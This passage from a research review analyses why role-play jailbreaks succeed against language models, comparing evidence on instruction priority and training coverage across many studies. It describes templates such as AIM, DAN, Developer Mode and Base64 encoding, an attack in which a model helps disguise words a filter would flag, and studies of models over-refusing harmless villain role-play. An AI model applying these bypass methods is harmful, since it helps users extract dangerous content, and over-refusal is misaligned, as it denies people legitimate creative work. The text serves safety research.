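To separate priority from coverage, a researcher would train a model without role-play data to rank its instructions, then test it on role-play jailbreaks. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues came close to this experiment in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025). They trained models on 7,192 tasks unrelated to safety, with rules about matters such as format and keywords. In half of the tasks, the user's message conflicted with the system message, and they rewarded the model for obeying the system message.

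The safety tests used a system message that included an instruction not to answer dangerous questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 86.7% | 96.4% |
| Safety rules in the system message | 70.5% | 99.2% |
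| Safety rules and a statement of the ranking | 64.1% | 99.2% |
| The same, after training without conflicts | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| The same, after training with conflicts | 41.3% | 97.6% |

Training on compatible instructions lowered the success rate by about 6 points, and replacing half of those instructions with conflicting ones lowered it by nearly 17 more. The model therefore learned something about resolving conflicts that it could apply to a new subject. This is the strongest evidence here that priority is a cause of jailbreaks in general. The full training also lowered the rate in the four other models, by 14 to 19 points compared with the same prompt before training.

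These rates combine different kinds of jailbreak, so they don't show how much the training helped against role-play. Qwen's developers had also already trained the model, possibly on refusals of role-play, and learning the hierarchy may have made that earlier training more effective. The added rules also don't clearly put harmlessness first, because they end with the statement that the model is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant. In the newest model, Qwen3.6 35B, adding these rules before any new training raised the jailbreak success rate from 29.7% to 37.3%.

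Guo and colleagues applied a similar method to OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. Their tasks included keeping a PIN secret and replying only in valid JSON, so a short program could grade the answers. They excluded jailbreaks because a program can't reliably judge harmful content. With a safety policy in the system message, the trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases on a set of difficult conversations like those in ordinary use, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

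However, another model wrote the conflicting messages during training. It was told to try different strategies and could revise each attack after seeing the result. Some of its attacks may have used role-play, in which case the training covered the form of a role-play jailbreak without any harmful content. A cleaner experiment would filter out these attacks. The learned ranking also wasn't strict. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

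A full test of the two accounts would start from an open model whose safety data is public and contains no role-play. Researchers would train one copy to rank harmless instructions by priority, and another to refuse harmful requests in role-play, using examples that don't mention a ranking. They would then give both copies the same safety policy and test them on familiar and unfamiliar characters. If lack of priority is the main cause, the first copy should become safer with all characters. If lack of coverage is the main cause, the second should improve most with characters like those in its training data, and the first should improve little.

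Suitable training data for the first copy exists. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds conflicts from pairs of text-processing instructions and uses programs to produce the preferred and rejected replies. A third copy, trained on the same instructions without conflicts, would show whether any benefit came from the ranking or just from more training in following rules.

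### Values in pretraining

Wei and colleagues suggested that fully resolving competing objectives might require building human values into a model from pretraining onward. If pretraining taught a model to avoid harmful continuations, its tendency to produce plausible text would no longer work against safety training.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests one form of this idea by adding reflections on safety to the training text. It compares models trained on these reflections both during and after pretraining with models trained on them only afterward. The models trained in both stages correctly identified more of the unsafe replies, by over 10 percentage points. Their tendency to reflect also persisted better through later fine-tuning, while the other models lost it quickly.

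Neither comparison measures whether a model refuses harmful requests in role-play. Identifying an unsafe reply is also different from refusing to write one, and many role-play jailbreaks succeed even though the model recognizes the harm. The better resistance to fine-tuning is more relevant because it suggests that safety learned in pretraining is harder to override, although fine-tuning changes a model's weights and a role-play prompt does not.

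The study's explanation for the better identification also has more to do with coverage than with priority. It suggests that the model benefited from training on reflections in the much wider range of contexts in pretraining text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding reflections to every kind of pretraining text except fiction, scripts and forum role-play. If the resulting model resisted role-play jailbreaks as well as one trained on reflections in every kind of text, coverage of role-play could not explain its resistance.

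Changing pretraining is expensive, and developers can't do it once a model is trained. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) therefore explores reusing safety pretraining across models through distillation, in which one model learns from another. Distillation would make the approach more practical but the cause of any safety improvement harder to identify, because the examples used to transfer the safety behavior could also broaden the coverage of safety training.

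### The cost to harmless role-play

Giving harmlessness priority can make the model too cautious, because it has to judge which requests are harmful. If it always judged correctly, harmless stories would be unaffected, since there would be nothing to override. Zhang and colleagues tested their prompt on 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Refusals rose from 17.2% to 24.0% in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and from 8.4% to 38.4% in Vicuna 13B. Across all seven models, the average refusal rate was 36.3% with their prompt and 51.4% with the safety reminder.

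Training can reduce this drawback if it also penalizes unnecessary refusals. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests written to look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message said was not confidential. Without these requests, their model's helpfulness score on the safety tests was 0.613 instead of 0.773, while its safety score was only slightly higher (0.974 instead of 0.957). When Zheng and colleagues turned off reasoning during training, Qwen3 8B answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (77.6%), but fewer of the harmful ones succeeded (27.6%).

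These figures don't show how often the models would refuse to write a harmless villain. In a small direct test by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 resisted all their role-play attacks but also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play prompts. Its apparent training against harmful role-play may have taught it to reject the format or the characters regardless of the request.

Some proposed rules would make this problem worse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that user instructions should not be able to redefine a model's role. Taken literally, this would rule out most ordinary role-play, because it starts with a user asking the model to be someone else. A rule against harmful content is narrower, since it would let the model play a burglar but not teach burglary.

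In one example, Zhang and colleagues placed the question about adult dating apps inside a jailbreak prompt, and the model trained on the ranking gave ordinary, harmless advice in a chatty voice. They suggest that training only on refusals encourages a model to reject any prompt that resembles the jailbreaks in its training data.

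## Fixes that extend safety training to role-play

If role-play jailbreaks work because safety training doesn't cover role-play, developers should be able to stop them by adding refusals of harmful role-play to the training data. The mismatched-generalization account predicts that this will help most on prompts similar to the new examples. Suppose that training on the burglar prompt closes its gap as in the log-odds illustration, adding 4.6 to the log-odds of refusal and raising the refusal rate from 9% to 91%. If the model also starts out refusing a smuggler prompt 9% of the time, and half of the increase in log-odds carries over because the model represents the two prompts similarly, it will refuse the smuggler prompt 50% of the time. For a character so different that nothing carries over, the rate stays at 9%.

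The increase can also affect harmless prompts. Suppose the odds that the model refuses a harmless question put to the burglar are 1:1000. If training raises the log-odds by the same 4.6, the model will refuse the question about 9% of the time. To prevent this, the developer has to include harmless role-play in the training data too.

The account also predicts that models will need broader safety training as their abilities grow. A model that can play 100 characters in 10 formats and discuss 20 kinds of harm can combine them in 20,000 ways, and learning one more format adds 2,000. If training on each character, format and harm once taught the model to refuse harmful requests in every combination, about 130 well-chosen examples might be enough. If refusal doesn't carry over to new combinations, the developer needs far more. Wei and colleagues expect the number of possible attacks to grow combinatorially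 as models improve.

### Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues found something close to a natural experiment in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced in April 2023. They infer from Anthropic's red-teaming paper and API documentation that the company had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The table compares Claude with GPT-4 on the 32 harmful requests. The last column shows whether Claude answered a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", asked in the same kind of prompt.

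| Prompt | GPT-4, harmful answers | Claude v1.3, harmful answers | Claude v1.3, harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 75% | 0% | Not answered |
| Developer Mode | 53% | 0% | Answered |
| Developer Mode, with a rant | 50% | 9% | Answered |
| Evil Confidant | 0% | 0% | Not answered |
| Prescribed opening | 22% | 0% | Answered |
| Encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% | Answered |
| Rules that exclude refusal phrases | 25% | 16% | Answered |
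| Rules on style | 22% | 25% | Answered |
| Request hidden among unrelated tasks | 44% | 47% | Answered |
| Base64 with a prescribed opening and both sets of rules | 69% | 84% | Answered |

The contrast is sharpest for AIM, which never worked on Claude, even on the larger set of 317 requests. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack had a 0% success rate on Claude, but their results show three harmful answers under one version of Developer Mode. That version asks for a rant about the request, followed by a prescribed sentence that rejects the rules, so it resembles a prescribed opening more than the other role-play attacks do.

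Claude's resistance to role-play fits mismatched generalization well, because Anthropic had apparently added role-play to its safety training data. Competing objectives could also explain the resistance, if the training taught Claude to put harmlessness ahead of its role. But a general priority for harmlessness should also have protected Claude from other plain-language attacks, and the two sets of rules worked on it nearly as well as on GPT-4. Claude's resistance to the prescribed opening and the encyclopedia prompt complicates the pattern. Role-play training may have covered the opening, which starts with a villain's laugh, but the encyclopedia prompt involves no character.

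Competing objectives has more trouble explaining the responses to the harmless question. Answering it would do no harm, yet Claude refused it under AIM and Evil Confidant, while GPT-4 answered it under all four role-play prompts. Claude had probably learned to reject those prompts, or characters described as unethical, whatever the user asked. One would expect this if its training data paired such characters only with harmful requests. Under both versions of Developer Mode, however, Claude answered the harmless question and refused almost all the harmful ones, so its training didn't always produce a blanket refusal. The results for harmless requests come from only one question.

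For all 32 harmful requests (100%), at least one of the 28 attacks got an answer from Claude. Wei and colleagues conclude that training against particular attacks is insufficient. The 100% figure is less striking than it sounds, because each request was tried with 28 attacks and the best single attack worked on 84% of requests. If the four most successful attacks (84%, 81%, 66% and 59%) had worked independently of one another, at least one of them would have succeeded on 99.6% of requests.

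The attacks that still worked are more informative. They included hiding the request among unrelated tasks, which Wei and colleagues use as an example of mismatched generalization, and excluding refusal phrases, which they use as an example of competing objectives. The third result therefore supports the prediction that role-play training has a local effect, but it doesn't favor either explanation for the remaining failures. The experiment also lacks a version of Claude without the role-play training, and Claude and GPT-4 differed in many other ways.

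### Whether refusals carry over to role-play and to new characters

A better test uses models whose safety data is known. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* fine-tuned six small models on ordinary conversations and 240 refusals of plain harmful questions, with no jailbreak templates. It then tested them on other harmful questions, both plain and inside templates like DAN. The table gives attack success rates on the English questions. The last column is for models trained on a "safe role", described below.

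| Model | Templates, before training | Plain questions, after refusal training | Templates, after refusal training | Templates, after safe-role training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.8% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 1.8% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.7% | 0.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| LRC 4B | 70.3% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 61.5% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
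| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

All six models learned to refuse nearly all plain questions, but the effect on templates varied widely. In Gemma, the refusals carried over to nearly all the English templates, although the attack success rate on a Chinese set fell only to 15.0%. In LRC, most template attacks still worked. Because the same data gave one model good coverage and another very little, a developer can't determine coverage by checking whether the data includes role-play. The failures also don't rule out competing objectives, since DAN-style templates both look unfamiliar and pressure a model to comply.

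The safe-role method trains the model to be an invented character who is honest, kind and competent. A larger model answered personality and values questionnaires as this character, then turned many of the questions into everyday scenes. The training data also included the character's refusals of the same 240 harmful questions. If role-play jailbreaks work by replacing the assistant with someone else, a more firmly established good character should resist them better. The method did better than ordinary refusals in Gemma, Llama and LRC, no better in Qwen2.5 3B, and worse in both instruct models.

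Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, trained models directly on harmful role-play. They used an automated search to find personas that made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests. They chose 100 of these personas and built 10,000 training examples, each pairing a safe reply with a harmful one. They then tested the models with new personas that a different search developed from descriptions of personality types.

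With the new personas, Qwen gave harmful answers to 60.1% of requests before training and 9.9% after, while Llama's rate fell from 30.2% to 7.2%. Refusals learned with some characters can evidently carry over to others, so the problem looks more manageable than the number of possible characters suggests.

The new personas, however, may share a style with the old ones even though they describe different people, because both searches used the same instructions for rewriting and combining personas. The training also included 10,000 examples with no persona, so the researchers would need to train a copy of each model without the role-play examples to show how much those examples contributed.

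Li and colleagues lowered the rates further, to 5.4% and 5.2%, by adding a term to the training loss. For a harmful request q and a persona p, the term is

KL( π(·|q) ‖ π(·|p, q) ).

One fix penalizes the difference between the model's replies with and without a persona. Training holds the distribution of replies without the persona fixed, so it moves the in-character replies closer to the model's ordinary refusals. The aim is to make the model equally likely to reply safely whichever character it plays.

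This goal has drawbacks. The term compares whole replies, so it also encourages the villain to refuse in the assistant's voice. Qin and colleagues also found that playing a paragon often makes a model safer than it is without role-play, but a paragon like Superman could no longer do this if the probability of a safe reply were the same for every character.

Training helped least on the requests from Shen and colleagues' *Do Anything Now*, where the success rate of attacks using the new personas fell only to 17.6% for Qwen and 13.3% for Llama. But before training, Qwen already answered 32.9% of these requests without a persona, and Llama answered 13.3%. The remaining failures may therefore have little to do with the personas.

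*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a model to refuse a disguised request just as it refuses the plain one. Its training set has 100 harmful requests and its test set has 100 others, but both sets use the same format of disguise. The test can therefore show that the training carries over to new requests, but not whether it would carry over to a new kind of role-play.

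### Villains in harmless fiction after safety training

Claude v1.3's refusal to answer "unicorn" suggests that training against role-play could make a model useless for fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 models play characters of different morality. They took 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of the four moral levels that Qin and colleagues also use, and told each model to continue a scene as an expert actor. A judge model deducted points for anything out of character.

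Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival's fortress. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score (2.96), wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and threats. Yi and colleagues think that safety training discourages deceptive language more than open aggression, so models turn scheming characters into aggressive ones.

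They attribute the decline to safety training in general, and cite the Claude models, which ranked between 10th and 16th at playing villains despite being near the top of a general chatbot ranking. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored even lower on villains, and nothing in the study suggests that their safety training was stricter than Claude's. The study compares finished models that differ in many ways.

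The scores for individual traits also fit the explanation poorly. Negative traits had a somewhat higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 compared with 3.16). But models are not trained to avoid loyalty, and its penalty in paragons (3.43) was slightly higher than the penalties for manipulativeness (3.39) and cruelty (3.33) in villains. Villains may instead be harder to write, or rarer in the text models learn from. They made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection from which Yi and colleagues drew their test.

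Acting quality dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, and Qin and colleagues found the sharpest rise in harmful answers at the same step. A model can therefore play a selfish character badly and still be easy to jailbreak through that role, so poor acting is not evidence of good safety training. A developer might be able to improve both acting and safety.

To measure how refusal training affects role-play, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training. Li and colleagues did this with CharacterEval, a role-playing benchmark. Their models' average scores for consistency, conversation and appeal ranged from 2.69 to 3.65 before training and fell by at most 0.06. Refusals of harmless requests rose more noticeably, from 5.4% to 9.1% in Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% in Llama. But those requests were mostly ordinary questions that sound dangerous, and the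 CharacterEval averages don't separate villains from heroes, so neither result measures how well the models play villains. Running Yi and colleagues' villain scenes on Li and colleagues' models would test this much more directly.

### Fine-tuning a model to play a character

Companies that offer character chatbots often fine-tune a model to play a character, and this can undo safety training. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on dialogue for one role. The average role-playing score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while the refusal rate for plain harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

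The effect depended heavily on the role. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copies trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%. The gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is better evidence that the character matters than the average drop in refusals, since any fine-tuning can weaken refusals. However, the study measured refusals and not harmful compliance, so some of Freddy's non-refusals may have been threats with no useful content.

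The role-play data consisted of dialogue, not answers to harmful requests, yet the models became less likely to refuse such requests. Training that extends a model's ability to play a character can therefore narrow what its earlier safety training covers, as well as adding new behavior that the safety training never covered.

Zhao and colleagues try to separate the training data that teaches the role from the data that weakens refusals. For each example, they measure how much more likely the reply becomes when the model is told to play the role, and how much more likely it becomes when those instructions also encourage unsafe behavior. Both scores are log-ratios, like the implicit reward that Xie and colleagues use. If the second score is higher, the method marks the example as risky and penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior on it. It marked about 41% of Gaston's examples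 and 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

The table gives average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests for ten of the roles.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary role-play fine-tuning | With the safety penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The penalty recovered more than half of the lost refusals in all three models, and role-playing scores were about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that a model may be able to play a convincing villain while still refusing to teach a crime.

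Resistance to jailbreaks changed less predictably. Across five attacks, ordinary role-play fine-tuning cut Llama's average refusal rate from 78.8% to 46.1% but slightly raised Qwen's and Gemma's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had become worse at reading ciphers and requests hidden in code. If so, part of the gap between the models' abilities and their safeguards closed because the models lost an ability, without any improvement in the safeguards. Only one of the five attacks, AIM, is an obvious role-play prompt, so the average is weak evidence of how fine-tuning affects role-play jailbreaks.

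### Evidence on recent models

Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Yi and colleagues' results cover much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only up to autumn 2025. They also measure acting rather than compliance with harmful requests. The results suggest that Anthropic's models no longer refuse all villain roles, although a scene from a novel is a much less demanding test than AIM.

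Qin and colleagues' 2026 study is more relevant to harmful compliance. When playing villains, Gemini 3 Flash usually gave harmful answers and GPT-OSS 20B almost never did, so newer models differ widely. None of these role-play studies tested the flagship models released in 2026, so we can't assume that either result holds for them.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, could fill this gap by reporting role-play separately. A single success rate for all jailbreaks would hide a pattern like that of Claude v1.3, which almost never failed on role-play but often failed on other attacks. A useful report would also give the refusal rate for harmless requests inside the same role-play prompts, because otherwise a model that refuses to play any villain would look perfectly safe.

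### Safety-capability parity and separate classifiers

Wei and colleagues argue that developers can't keep up by adding examples for each new attack. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. In their example, a filter can't read Base64 but the model it guards can, so an attacker can get past the filter by encoding the request and asking for an encoded reply. More capable models may also find ways to hide information from human reviewers.

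An attacker can use a model's own abilities against its safeguards. In one attack, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the words in a request that a content filter would probably flag, then disguised those words. When they asked the models to invent their own disguises, Claude came up with Base64 and GPT-4 with Spanish with some letters replaced by symbols.

Parity between the safeguard and the model matters less for the typical role-play jailbreak, which states its request openly. A fairly simple filter could notice the question about locks. It would have more trouble with the burglar's reply if the method were spread over several pages of dialogue. To catch that, a safeguard would need to follow the story about as well as the model that wrote it.

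But equal ability isn't enough, because models often recognize a harmful request inside a role-play and answer anyway.

Angell and colleagues therefore favor classifiers outside the model, which check its prompts or replies and block harmful ones. The model still has to balance helpfulness, its role and harmlessness, but the classifier doesn't have to play a character or please the user. It can also judge a finished reply, which may be easier than deciding at the first word whether to write one. Developers can also update it without retraining the model. Angell and colleagues argue for these advantages but did not test a classifier themselves.

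A classifier's training data can also have gaps. One trained mainly on direct answers could plausibly overlook a harmful recipe inside a story, as the trained classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of judges may have done. Its developers would need to train it on fiction too, including many harmless stories with villains.

False alarms are a particular concern because most role-play is harmless. Suppose that one role-play reply in 1,000 contains usable harmful content, and that a classifier catches 95% of those replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would then block about ten harmless replies for every harmful one. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut this to about one.
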